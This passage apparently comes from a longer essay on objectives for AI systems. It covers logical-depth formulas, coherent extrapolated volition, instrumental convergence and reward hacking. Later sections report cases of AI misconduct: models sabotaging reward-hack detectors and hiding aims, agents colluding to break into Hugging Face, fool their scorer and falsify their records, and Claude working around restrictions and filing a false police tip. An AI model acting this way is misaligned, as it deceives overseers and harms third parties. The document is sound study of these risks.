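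Information gain suits Musk's argument better, because people are complicated and an agent that killed them would lose the chance to learn from them. But the agent would still choose the most informative treatment of people. Suppose it has two equally likely theories of how people behave in a famine, and both make the same predictions about people who have enough to eat. Watching a prosperous city would give it 0 bits of information about which theory is right, while causing a famine could give it 1 bit, so an agent that values only information would have no reason to prefer the prosperous city.

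Musk's point about robots is partly right. A knowledge-seeking agent has some reason to keep people if doing so takes few resources and losing them is irreversible, but that reason doesn't extend to keeping all of them. A random sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate, to within about one percentage point, the share of humanity with a given trait. The agent might also be able to preserve most of what it wants to know as scans and records.

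Musk compared people with rocks and with identical robots, but an agent that maximises knowledge would compare them with every other use of the same resources. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that happy, healthy, free people are not a particularly efficient means of producing truths. Mowshowitz adds that if the AI values variety, it could make its robots different from one another.

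Some questions can be answered only if people are free. For example, an agent can't learn how a civilisation develops without interference if it experiments on that civilisation. The need to avoid interfering might protect one population for a time, but the agent could still experiment on others, and the protection would weaken as the agent learned. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent with finite initial uncertainty can gain only a finite amount of information. Each discovery about people therefore leaves the agent with less reason to keep watching them.

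A commitment to truth doesn't make an agent care about people either. Patel pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries. Musk replied that they worked in systems they could not escape and didn't necessarily believe in. That may excuse some of them, but in saying it Musk concedes that people can do good physics while serving a harmful regime. Musk also argued that an AI cannot fool physics, so experiments would keep it truthful. Patel answered that it could still deceive people about what it had done.

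In a Tablet magazine interview published on December 1, 2026, Musk praised a different objective, one he had heard at a safety conference in Puerto Rico years earlier. According to 虎嗅网's translation, the AI would maximise humanity's total freedom of action, letting people do what they want as long as they don't harm others. This objective makes people's freedom a goal in itself, whereas an AI whose only goal was to understand the universe would have reason to preserve that freedom only as long as it could learn more from free people than from captive ones.

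## Measures of civilisational progress as objectives

A designer could reward the advance of civilisation as a whole, instead of hoping that a curious AI would find people worth keeping. The reward function would need a number that rises as civilisation advances.

### Output, energy and knowledge

The most familiar candidate is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces for final use. GDP counts new factories as output, so it could be high even if automated factories built only more factories and no consumers were left. An agent could also raise GDP by polluting rivers and selling bottled water, because clean river water has no market price and so isn't counted.

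In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by the power they use. Humanity uses about $2\times10^{13}$ watts, and the sun emits about $4\times10^{26}$. An agent that surrounded the sun with collectors and used the power to run electric heaters would multiply humanity's score on this scale by about 20 trillion and leave the Earth in darkness.

Vidal and Delahaye point out in *Universal Ethics* that more refined energy measures have similar faults. One divides the energy flowing through a system by its mass, which gives every painting a score of zero. Another counts the solar energy that went into making an object, so an aluminium ingot scores highly. Measuring energy use also misses gains in efficiency. A modern microprocessor performs about a million times as many operations per unit of energy as a computer from 40 years earlier.

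An agent rewarded for the amount of knowledge a civilisation produces would have a reason to turn the Earth into computers that print true statements. Even if every statement were important, the agent could maximise this objective with nobody alive to read them.

Combining the indices does not help much, even if the objective multiplies output, energy use and knowledge so that a zero in any one makes the total zero. Automated factories could build solar collectors to power computers that prove theorems, and this economy would score highly on all three measures without any people in it.

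### Logical depth

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, wanted a measure of complexity that could rise only through a long history. The usual quantities in physics don't have this property. In *Complexity in the Universe* (Bennett, 1994), he notes that a vat of nitroglycerine has more free energy than a human body but is much less complex. The information needed to describe an object is also a poor measure, because it is highest for random noise.

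Bennett's alternative is logical depth. *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) describes it as the "number-crunching" needed to produce an object from a nearly minimal description. Depth depends on how long the shortest descriptions take to run, unlike compression progress, which rewards an agent for finding a shorter description.

A string of a million zeros is shallow because a tiny program prints it quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because their shortest description is essentially the list of results, which a computer can print quickly. The second million digits of π look random, but a short program can produce them by computing π and discarding the first million digits. This takes much longer than printing a list, so the digits may be deep, although Bennett had no proof that they are.

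The formal definition covers all the programs that produce an object, because the very shortest one might be unusually slow. Suppose a computer runs a program chosen by tossing coins. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that it prints $x$ and stops, and $P_t(x)$ the probability that it does so within $t$ steps. Then $x$ is $t$-deep with $b$ bits of confidence if

$$\frac{P_t(x)}{P(x)}<2^{-b}$$

With $b=20$, a random program that produces $x$ has less than a one-in-a-million chance of having done so within $t$ steps. A long program that simply spells out $x$ hardly affects the result, because coin tosses are very unlikely to produce it.

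Bennett proved a slow-growth law for depth, which says that a quick process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. For example, a sterile bottle of nutrients will almost never produce a bacterium by itself, because the first bacterium took a long time to evolve. But one bacterium can soon fill the bottle with descendants, and the full bottle is only slightly more complex than the single cell.

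### Depth as a measure of good

In a 2013 talk, *Computation and Civilization*, Bennett considered depth as a measure of good that does not put humans at the centre. By this measure, a good deed would build something hard to replace. Destroying the last copy of a book or the last members of a species would be especially bad, because nothing else contains the same complex information.

Bennett himself objected that a nuclear weapon is complex but not good, and replied that one should average over the consequences. Hiroshima lost private thoughts, relationships and objects that nobody could reconstruct from the rubble. He also worried that many happy lives might count for little more than one, like many copies of a good book, but answered that people's experiences hardly overlap. He concluded that an ethics based on mathematics was possible in theory but unlikely to appeal to many people in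 practice.

Vidal and Delahaye adopt depth as an intrinsic value and show that a designer must also decide how to measure the total depth of several objects. If two identical books each have a depth of 10, their combined depth is about 10, but the sum of their separate depths is 20. An agent that maximises the sum can double its score by copying what already exists. An agent that maximises the combined depth loses little by destroying one of two similar villages. Under a strict application, a genius would also be worth more than an average person. Vidal and Delahaye avoid this by assuming that all lives have equal value, which does not follow from valuing depth.

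They also cite Bitcoin's blockchain, its record of transactions, as a deep object. Computers extend it by making huge numbers of guesses until one passes a test. An agent could therefore create depth by covering the planet with Bitcoin-mining machines.

Depth also does not require anyone to be alive. Bennett counts fossils and dead bodies as complex, and once argued that a discarded pull-tab from a beer can had probably made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilisation that produced the can.

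### A formula that includes human history

In 2014 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, tried to tie depth to people. *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence* asks what an all-powerful optimiser, or "supercontroller", should maximise if humanity is to continue. Let $u$ describe the universe at some future time and $h$ describe humanity now, including its DNA, brains, culture and history. $D(u)$ is the depth of the universe, and $D(u/h)$ is its depth for a computer that already has $h$. The first proposal was to maximise

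$$f(u)=\frac{D(u/h)}{D(u)}$$

The proposer wanted a deep future that built on human history, and put $D(u)$ in the denominator to penalise computation that had nothing to do with people. But the formula gives a higher score to a future that discards human history. If machines erase humanity and start again, knowing human history $h$ doesn't help compute the result, so $D(u/h)=D(u)$ and the score is 1. The score is lower if civilisation continues, because knowing $h$ then saves work.

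A commenter found that a machine could score even higher by encrypting the result of a long computation, using a long run of random digits in $h$, such as accidents in human DNA, as the secret key. The output looks like noise without $h$, so it is shallow, but its shortest description given $h$ is the long computation, so it becomes deep. If the two depths are 1 and 1,000, the score is 1,000. The proposer agreed that something was seriously wrong with the formula.

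The next attempt added the depth of humanity to the numerator, and a third, set out in *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, replaced the ratio with a difference:

$$g(u)=D(u)-D(u/h)$$

The table compares the three formulas using invented depths. Humanity has a depth of 40, and both futures have a depth of 100. Knowing $h$ cuts the remaining work to 60 only in the future where civilisation has continued.

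| Formula | Civilisation continues | Machines erase humanity |
|---|---|---|
| $D(u/h)/D(u)$ | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| $\big(D(h)+D(u/h)\big)/D(u)$ | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| $D(u)-D(u/h)$ | 40 | 0 |

Only the last formula ranks these two futures correctly. The proposer made the same comparison between a future in which human life continues for a few thousand years and one in which self-copying machines cover the Earth.

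### An archive scores as well as a civilisation

The difference has a ceiling. One way to compute the future universe from nothing is to compute $h$ first and continue from there, which takes about $D(h)+D(u/h)$. So $D(u)$ cannot be much larger than that sum, and

$$g(u)=D(u)-D(u/h)\lesssim D(h)$$

The proposer had written down a rough inequality that implies this ceiling, but did not discuss what it meant for the objective. The ceiling is only approximate, because the slow-growth law itself allows some slack. Still, many very different futures reach it:

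| Future | $D(u)$ | $D(u/h)$ | $g(u)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flourishing civilisation | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| People used as parts of a computer | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Endless scrambling of the record of humanity | 1,000 | 960 | 40 |
| A static archive of the record, with nobody alive | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Commenters had raised the two middle cases. In one, a supercontroller makes people carry out the steps of a giant calculation. The proposer replied that the depth of that world would not be due to humanity, and contrasted it with a world where everybody makes art about the human condition. The commenter saw no reason to expect a predictable difference in depth between the two. The two worlds can tie under the difference formula because both preserve what $h$ contains.

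In the other case, the machine runs $h$ through a hash function, which scrambles data into a random-looking string, then keeps hashing each result. The universe becomes much easier to compute for someone who knows $h$, but it uses no interesting feature of humanity. The proposer objected that hashing once and filling space with copies would limit the universe's depth. A single hash would not be enough, since a few hundred bits are quick to print directly, but the commenter had already moved to endless hashing, which avoids that limit.

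The archive is the most damaging case because it is the easiest to build. A living civilisation forgets things, and each loss could lower $g$, whereas an archive on durable discs keeps the score at its maximum. The proposer claimed that the formula would keep humanity in existence, not that it would create a utopia. When a commenter imagined robots killing everyone after storing scans of their brains, the proposer compared this to freezing the sick until a cure exists and thought it might still count as preserving humanity. Most people would want the objective to exclude that future.

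The proposer had also suggested replacing $h$ with newer descriptions as history continued. This would raise the ceiling as civilisation grew, so an archive would fall behind. But the supercontroller could then raise its score by adding deep material to the human record, and endless hashing would again be an easy way to produce it.

#### The weighted version

Because ordinary depth is based on the fastest route to an object, the proposer worried that it might preserve something inessential about humanity. A variant, $D^*$, averages the computing time over all the programs that could produce the object, giving more weight to simpler ones:

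$$g^*(u)=D^*(u)-D^*(u/h)$$

Every process that leads to present-day humanity then gets some weight, including the one by which people work out their values. The proposer says this weighting would only slightly favour futures that continue that moral development.

Another problem is that the average is infinite if each extra bit halves a program's weight, as in AIXI. Any program that prints $u$ can first run an unrelated computation, and a few extra bits can lengthen this delay far more than they reduce the weight. Both terms of $g^*$ are then infinite, so their difference is undefined. The designer could give slow programs less weight, but that would move $D^*$ back towards the fastest route.

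#### Who defines humanity?

Another commenter argued that the formula's usefulness depended almost entirely on $h$. Anyone who could describe humanity well enough to put it in the formula could simply tell the machine not to let $h$ cease to exist. The proposer replied that $h$ could include everything that might matter about people, which would be easier than working out what does. But the simple instruction could use the same broad description, as the commenter pointed out, and $g$ might lead the machine to concentrate on parts of $h$ that nobody values.

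The formula also gives no guidance on ordinary choices. One commenter asked why it would rank a future in which a person stubs a toe a minute from now below one in which they don't. The proposer considered this irrelevant because stubbed toes don't threaten human survival. But the commenter was concerned about testing. If the formula can't rank two simple outcomes, a weak AI can't use it to improve people's lives, so its designers would learn whether it works only by giving it to a powerful AI. Depth is also uncomputable, so any real system would have to approximate it, and the designers would have no small successes to show that the approximation was good.

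### Survival and growth as final goals

*Research Notes*, another forum post, starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of instrumental goals that help with almost any final goal. These goals are self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. The post proposes that an AI adopt the human versions as final goals for humanity: survival, self-determination, self-improvement, invention and growth.

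People who disagree about religion or morality could still agree on these goals, which help with nearly any plan of life. The list also rules out some simple disasters. Keeping people in a zoo would prevent growth, and keeping their brains in vats would violate self-determination.

However, the goals apply to humanity as a whole, and the post would let the self-determination of the majority outweigh that of a minority. If everyone else died, a million survivors could still colonise the galaxy and keep inventing new machines forever, and humanity would have survived and grown. This outcome might score poorly on self-determination, depending on how the designer measures it.

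"Self-improvement" is even harder to define. A commenter noted that some readers will think of self-help books, others of redesigning the human body and others of reforming society. An AI that took it to mean biological engineering might help extremist eugenicists gain power. The poster agreed that the next step was to make the words measurable, but that is most of the difficulty.

Another commenter objected that replacing people's real final goals with instrumental ones is vulnerable to Goodhart's law. People value inventions for what they let them do. If invention is the final goal, an agent can achieve it by producing new devices that nobody wants. The poster could not think of such a failure if the goals were implemented ideally. But an ideal implementation would have to specify which inventions are worth having, which would reintroduce the values that the list was meant to replace.

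### Why human values resist a short formula

Yudkowsky argues that such failures happen because people value many different things and no short formula captures them all. A powerful optimiser will give up any amount of what the formula omits for a little more of what it includes. Leaving out a single value could be enough to cause a failure. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, robots look after people so thoroughly that they can no longer run their own lives. Yudkowsky compares putting human morality into a simple utility function to compressing "a large computer file down to 10 bits", which can distinguish only 1,024 files.

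*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) supports this with a thought experiment. An unstoppable genie will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral theory people give it, exactly and for ever. If the theory says to maximise pleasure, the genie might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience. If it says to minimise suffering, the genie might painlessly kill everybody. If it says to satisfy desires, the genie might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground.

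These cases show that several well-known theories would have consequences most people reject. They don't rule out a short theory that works, and some people accept the consequences. A commenter on the depth proposal noted that some thinkers would consider vast numbers of tiny happy beings the best possible outcome.

The comparison with file compression also needs a qualification. A short program can produce very complicated output if it runs for long enough, and logical depth measures this kind of complexity. If human values followed from simple laws and a long evolution, a short program might generate them but take too long to run in practice. But evolution also preserves accidents. Bennett estimates that different parts of a higher organism share at least a hundred million bits of information, partly because they carry the same genetic accidents. If some human values depend on accidents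 like these, no short program could recover them unless it was given a record of which accidents occurred.

The depth formula does not separate what people value from everything else in $h$, the complete description of humanity. Its proposer thought $h$ answered Yudkowsky because such a description contains human values somewhere, but it also contains diseases, prejudices and the history of every war.

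Designers in 2026 do not have to write values down as a short formula. A language model with billions of weights, trained on human writing, can usually distinguish a patient's request for less pain from a request to be killed. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much stronger against simple indices than against learned objectives. But a learned objective can still be wrong in unusual cases, and an optimiser tends to find those cases, as the policies that fooled their graders did.

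### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed his own alternative, which describes how an AI should find out what people value instead of listing the values. The AI would predict people's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. It would act where these wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

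For example, a patient may ask for a drug without knowing that they are allergic to it. Their extrapolated wish is for a different treatment. CEV applies the same idea to humanity's future. It also differs from depth in not requiring a complicated result. If wiser people would want a universe full of happy kittens, that would be the objective under CEV, whereas the depth formula would assign no value to the kittens' happiness.

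Muehlhauser and Helm recommend theories of this general kind, which they call ideal preference theories. Their evidence also shows why extrapolation is difficult, since experiments have found that people's preferences are often inconsistent. If somebody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the AI has to decide which preference to correct, and more information may not settle it. The result could also depend on the order in which the imagined person learns things. A person who reads the best case for a religion before the best case against it may end up with different values from one who reads them in the opposite order.

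Combining people adds another problem, even if each person is consistent. Suppose three equal groups rank three futures:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Majority voting can fail to give a winner, because two thirds of people might prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Yudkowsky's rule of acting only where people agree avoids choosing among the three options, but it may leave the AI with little to do. Somebody must also decide whose wishes count, including whether to consider children, animals or people not yet born.

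An AI told to satisfy people's desires could do so by changing what they want. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) prevents this if it extrapolates from people as they are before the AI intervenes. The AI would still need an accurate model of how those people would change, and a model detailed enough to predict a person's moral development might be a mind that could suffer.

CEV cannot serve directly as a training reward because there are no records of what wiser and better-informed people would want. A designer would have to reward agreement with a model's guess, and nobody could ask such people whether the guess was right.

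## How a scientific goal can produce harmful behaviour

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that an AI could do great harm while pursuing a goal as harmless as proving a theorem. In the story credited to him, an AI sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis and consumes the Earth to build supercomputers that can search for a proof more efficiently. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) takes the story from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* treats the story's origin as less certain and gives a larger version, in which the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers and exterminates humanity in the process.

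The AI in the story dismantles the planet because that improves its chance of finding a proof, not because it wants to hurt anyone or has malfunctioned. The argument that a real system might do something similar has three premises: the goal has no natural stopping point, resources help with almost any goal, and the goal includes no term for what the agent destroys.

### A goal with no stopping point

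Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which works equally well for a good goal or a pointless one. On this view, we can't rely on an AI clever enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis to see that a proof isn't worth destroying a planet for. Bostrom thinks it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that values only the decimals of π than one that values human welfare.

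Unlike computing the decimals of π, proving or disproving the Riemann hypothesis has an end point, but that may not be enough to stop an agent from using more resources. In Bostrom's example, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them and then keep using resources to recheck the count. Suppose a mathematical agent is 99% sure of its proof, and each further check cuts the remaining doubt to a tenth. The first check adds 0.9 percentage points of confidence, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. If the agent's objective has no penalty for checking, it never has a reason to stop. If each check carries a penalty equivalent to 0.05 percentage points of confidence, it stops after two.

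Most training gives AI systems a stopping point of this kind. An attempt at a problem ends after a fixed number of words or hours, and the reward for a correct proof is 1 however many times the system has checked it. AlphaProof also loses a point for every tactic. Systems trained on many such tasks have never been rewarded for a plan that continues after the attempt ends, so it would be odd for them to learn a boundless goal.

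A scientific goal can produce harmful behaviour because different goals can fit the same training. "Prove this theorem with the computers provided" and "prove this theorem by any means" lead to identical behaviour if the training environment offers no other means. Companies also want agents that keep working for days without giving up, and rewarding persistence reduces the difference between a task that lasts an hour and one that lasts until the agent succeeds.

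### Resources that help with almost any goal

The second premise comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argued that an AI with harmless goals can still be harmful. A transcript of his conference talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess while switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. It also has reasons to copy itself onto other machines, which protects it further, and to steal resources, which helps it play better. Omohundro expected such a robot to behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess."

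Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals end up with similar instrumental goals. Resources are useful to nearly all of them because advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything. Acquiring resources could also come to take very little effort, since an agent that can build a self-copying spacecraft needs to launch only one to get whatever its copies collect. Even an agent that cares only about its home planet could use the rest of the galaxy for computing and defence.

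Bostrom adds several exceptions. An agent that can't expand easily may gain too little from expanding to justify the effort, and one with strong competitors may find no unclaimed resources. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may not benefit enough from more intelligence or knowledge to justify acquiring them. The thesis predicts what a very powerful agent would have reason to do, but weaker agents may have different reasons or may not notice the ones they have.

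Evidence from current systems on this premise is mixed. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues set to write research papers left much of their budget unspent. In the OpenAI incident discussed below, however, agents sought wider access than they had been given.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, the optimal policies for most reward functions tend to keep their options open. Shutdown removes an agent's options, so these policies usually avoid it. The theorem covers optimal policies, whereas training produces policies that scored well on the training tasks and can be far from optimal on others.

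### No term for what the agent destroys

Benson-Tilsen and Soares tested the third premise in a simple model. They divide the universe into $n$ regions and let the agent's utility be a sum over the final state $s_i$ of each one:

$$U(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}U_i(s_i)$$

If $U_i$ has the same value for every state, the agent is indifferent to region $i$. It may still benefit from using the region, because resources collected there can help elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan that may borrow resources but returns them all and produces something new, as solar panels do once they have generated more energy than it took to make them. They show that adding a cheap lunch in an idle region to which the agent is indifferent never lowers its utility. It raises the utility whenever the agent's best plan elsewhere needs the extra resources.

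Suppose the agent values a proof at 1 and can build computers in its laboratory, in a desert and on the site of a city. The table shows how the agent's choice depends on how much it values leaving the city intact, using invented chances of success.

| Where the agent builds | Chance of a proof | Utility if the city is worth 0 | Utility if it is worth 0.03 | Utility if it is worth 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
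| Laboratory only | 60% | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Laboratory and desert | 75% | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| All three | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

An agent that is indifferent to the city builds on it to raise its chance of success by five percentage points, and so does an agent that values the city at 0.03. An agent that values the city at 0.10 leaves it alone, but only until a better computer raises the chance of success from building there above 85%. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise warn that people may not be safe even if the agent places some value on the region where they live.

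In the model, agents trade only while trade brings them more than taking resources by force. Waser had argued that intelligent systems would become ethical because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal. The model's agents leave people alone only if they give some value to the places where people live, or gain nothing by using those places. Tipler had expected AI to leave people alone because resources would be so plentiful. The model's main simplifications are that an action in one region affects other regions only through the agent's resources, and that the agent always finds the best feasible plan.

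This premise fits language models the least well of the three. Minsky's AI had a single goal and no opinion about anything else. A language model has been trained on a vast amount of human writing, including writing about cities and their value, and companies train it further to refuse harmful requests. It would almost certainly object if asked to demolish a city to prove a theorem. It is uncertain whether it would still object when the harm is less obvious and the task is harder to finish, and the incidents of 2026 are directly relevant to that question.

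### What the 2026 proof changes

A mathematician working with Claude has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, so one assumption in Minsky's story was wrong: the proof didn't need a planet's worth of computers.

People also guided the agent that produced the proof. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, attributes the proof to patient and judicious prompting of an unreleased model. The timeline in Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz summarises, runs from October 6 to November 16, and Alpöge chose the initial approach. Claude had no opportunity to take over the world's computers, so its good behaviour doesn't show whether it would do so if it could. Bostrom's warning concerns what happens when a system gains such an opportunity. An agent that cooperates because cooperation is its best route to a result would stop once it had a better one.

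Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, draws a more hopeful conclusion. He considers it lucky that AI reached superhuman research before it could act broadly in the world. He points out that Claude kept working instead of persuading Alpöge to try something easier, and that there was no news of it breaking into a university's computers to look for someone else's solution. He thinks that if such a system can work through 175,000 files of Lean code, it might do the same for research on AI safety. A commenter replied that this depends on whether AI safety has a solution to find, and that lasting control of a superintelligence may be much harder than the Riemann hypothesis. Snider's observations do count against the view that any AI with this much mathematical ability would already be trying to get free.

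The proof is stronger evidence about ability. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, said people had named it in advance as a warning sign more often than any other mathematical result. He compared it to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is short of weapons grade but shows that the process works. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, considers the possibility that such ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so that an AI could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Minsky's scenario requires an AI that can run factories and defeat human opposition, and the proof is little evidence of either ability.

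### Does a system want its reward?

The argument so far assumes an AI whose final goal is a proof. Rewarding proofs might not produce such an AI. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that reward shapes a system's behaviour but does not generally become the system's goal.

Turner's example is an AI whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which are about trash and bins. If the AI later learns what the button does, it could seize the button and press it all day. Turner sees no reason why it would, because training has never strengthened any thought about pressing buttons. This fits the mathematics of policy gradients, which doesn't require the policy to represent reward.

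If Turner is right, AIXI is a poor guide to trained systems, because it maximises reward by definition. His argument also gives us less reason to expect that rewarding proofs would produce an AI like Minsky's. Training on proofs might produce a collection of habits, such as trying induction early and stopping when the time is up, without giving the system a single goal.

Gwern objected that many algorithms do aim at reward. Ajeya Cotra gave a different reason for concern in a 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She argued that because human raters make mistakes, a model that understands how its developers train it can score higher by working out what they will reward than by always being honest. Training would then favour models that think about their scores.

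The two views are largely compatible. Turner's AI has no thoughts about the button during training, but a language model has already been trained on text about graders, benchmarks and reward hacking before reinforcement learning begins. If it reasons about how its grader works, and acting on that reasoning earns a high reward, the mechanism Turner describes will strengthen that way of reasoning. How much this happens depends largely on how often the system succeeds by cheating during training.

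### What a model learns from cheating

Anthropic tested the effects of cheating in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers started with a model that had learned only to predict text and gave it extra documents describing ways to pass coding tests without solving the problem. They then chose real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training on which those tricks worked, and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning.

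The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point, its scores also worsened on every test of other misconduct, although no reward had encouraged that misconduct. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, and its detectors were only 65% as effective as those of a normal model. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned privately in half of its answers about how to appear well behaved while hiding other aims.

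Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in chats, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

Changing the instructions had a much larger effect. In some runs, the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. It still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers attribute this to the way human writing associates cheating with other bad behaviour. They argue that a model that cheats against its developers' wishes learns that it is the kind of character who does such things, and that permission to cheat prevents this.

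This supports Turner's view that a reward doesn't determine which goals a system learns. The two groups of models cheated on the same tasks and earned the same kind of reward, yet one became far more dangerous. The study also gives designers of scientific rewards a reason to worry about small loopholes. A bug in a proof checker or an easily fooled grader could waste a training run, and a model that learned to exploit it might also behave worse elsewhere. However, the researchers supplied the tricks and picked the vulnerable tasks, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often.

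### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

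A mistake in the evaluation made many of these agents' tasks impossible. Stealing answers would not have helped much, since the agents already had another way to get them. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got each answer and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. At least 20% of the agents studied also showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to trick the scorer, not people.

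The incident closely matches some of Omohundro's predictions. He expected an intelligent system to treat any barrier as one more problem to solve. These agents had narrow tasks with a clear end, but they built shared tools, improved their internet access and gained control of a system they were only supposed to use. The tasks' limits did not restrain the agents because the tasks were impossible to finish.

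Other details fit the classic argument less well. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks, because the results would help the group. An agent whose only final goal was its own score would have had no reason to do this, unless it had already given up on succeeding. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined partly because they thought the research would be broadly useful and partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. The agents also went ahead even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, which Minsky's single-minded AI would not have needed to recognise.

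Anthropic described less dramatic cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this unacceptable, according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026). Such delays weaken Snider's inference from the lack of bad news in the days after the Riemann proof.

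### How often models cheat

Incidents show what can happen but not how common it is. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. These are the three best and two worst rates reported at the launch.

| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
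| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

High ability evidently doesn't have to come with cheating, because some of the most capable models are at the top of the table. The rates for the two Google models differ by a factor of nearly eight, so a company's general approach doesn't fully determine how often its models cheat either. The model with the lowest rate comes from OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face five months earlier. OpenAI may have reduced the tendency since then, but different tests can also give different results, and a model might behave better if it recognises a test.

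Even the lowest rate of cheating matters in a search that keeps only its best result. If each attempt independently had a 0.8% chance of cheating, there would be a 55% chance of at least one cheat in 100 attempts.

### From scorers to science

A research agent can easily be given an impossible task, as those other agents were. A conjecture may be false, a drug may not work and a published result may never have been real, and whoever sets the task doesn't know this beforehand. If the agent is rewarded only for a positive result, it can then get the reward only by deceiving the scorer. Epoch's agents moved towards this when they reran nearly identical experiments in search of a lucky score. A research agent is also likely to have the internet access, computing power and long running time to go further.

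The comparison is limited because the July agents' cybersecurity tasks required them to attack software, so breaking into a system was close to what their developers had asked them to practise. Also, none of the agents in these incidents is known to have had scientific knowledge as a goal in itself, and nobody has observed an AI seizing resources to learn more about nature.

Deceiving the scorer would bring an agent that did want knowledge no closer to a true proof, just as the delusion box brings a knowledge-seeking agent no closer to the facts. Such an agent would want the computers instead. A better scorer would therefore remove much of the July agents' motive but would not change the motive of Minsky's AI. Both kinds of agent would benefit from wider access and fewer restrictions, which the July agents pursued for the sake of a benchmark score.

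## Limiting what the objective asks for

A better scorer would not restrain an AI whose actual goal was to find a proof, so several researchers have looked for ways to get scientific ability without giving the system an open-ended scientific goal. Some restrict the system's knowledge, its actions or how far ahead it plans. Others don't impose these restrictions and try to make it care about people as well as results.

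### Science without knowledge of people

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a design called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and reward it for solving them. They would also examine its internal workings to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else.

The design leaves out knowledge of people because a system with no model of human beliefs would find it much harder to deceive anyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a theory about how their evaluation would detect cheating, and a STEM AI would have little basis for forming such a theory.

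Hubinger thought that the highest-scoring STEM AI would probably have instrumental goals that conflicted with human interests, even if it knew nothing about people. Developers would therefore need to stop the model from planning towards goals internally, or confine its planning to the immediate problem. The AI could also cause trouble indirectly by solving an engineering problem with a design for another AI, which nothing would confine to abstract problems.

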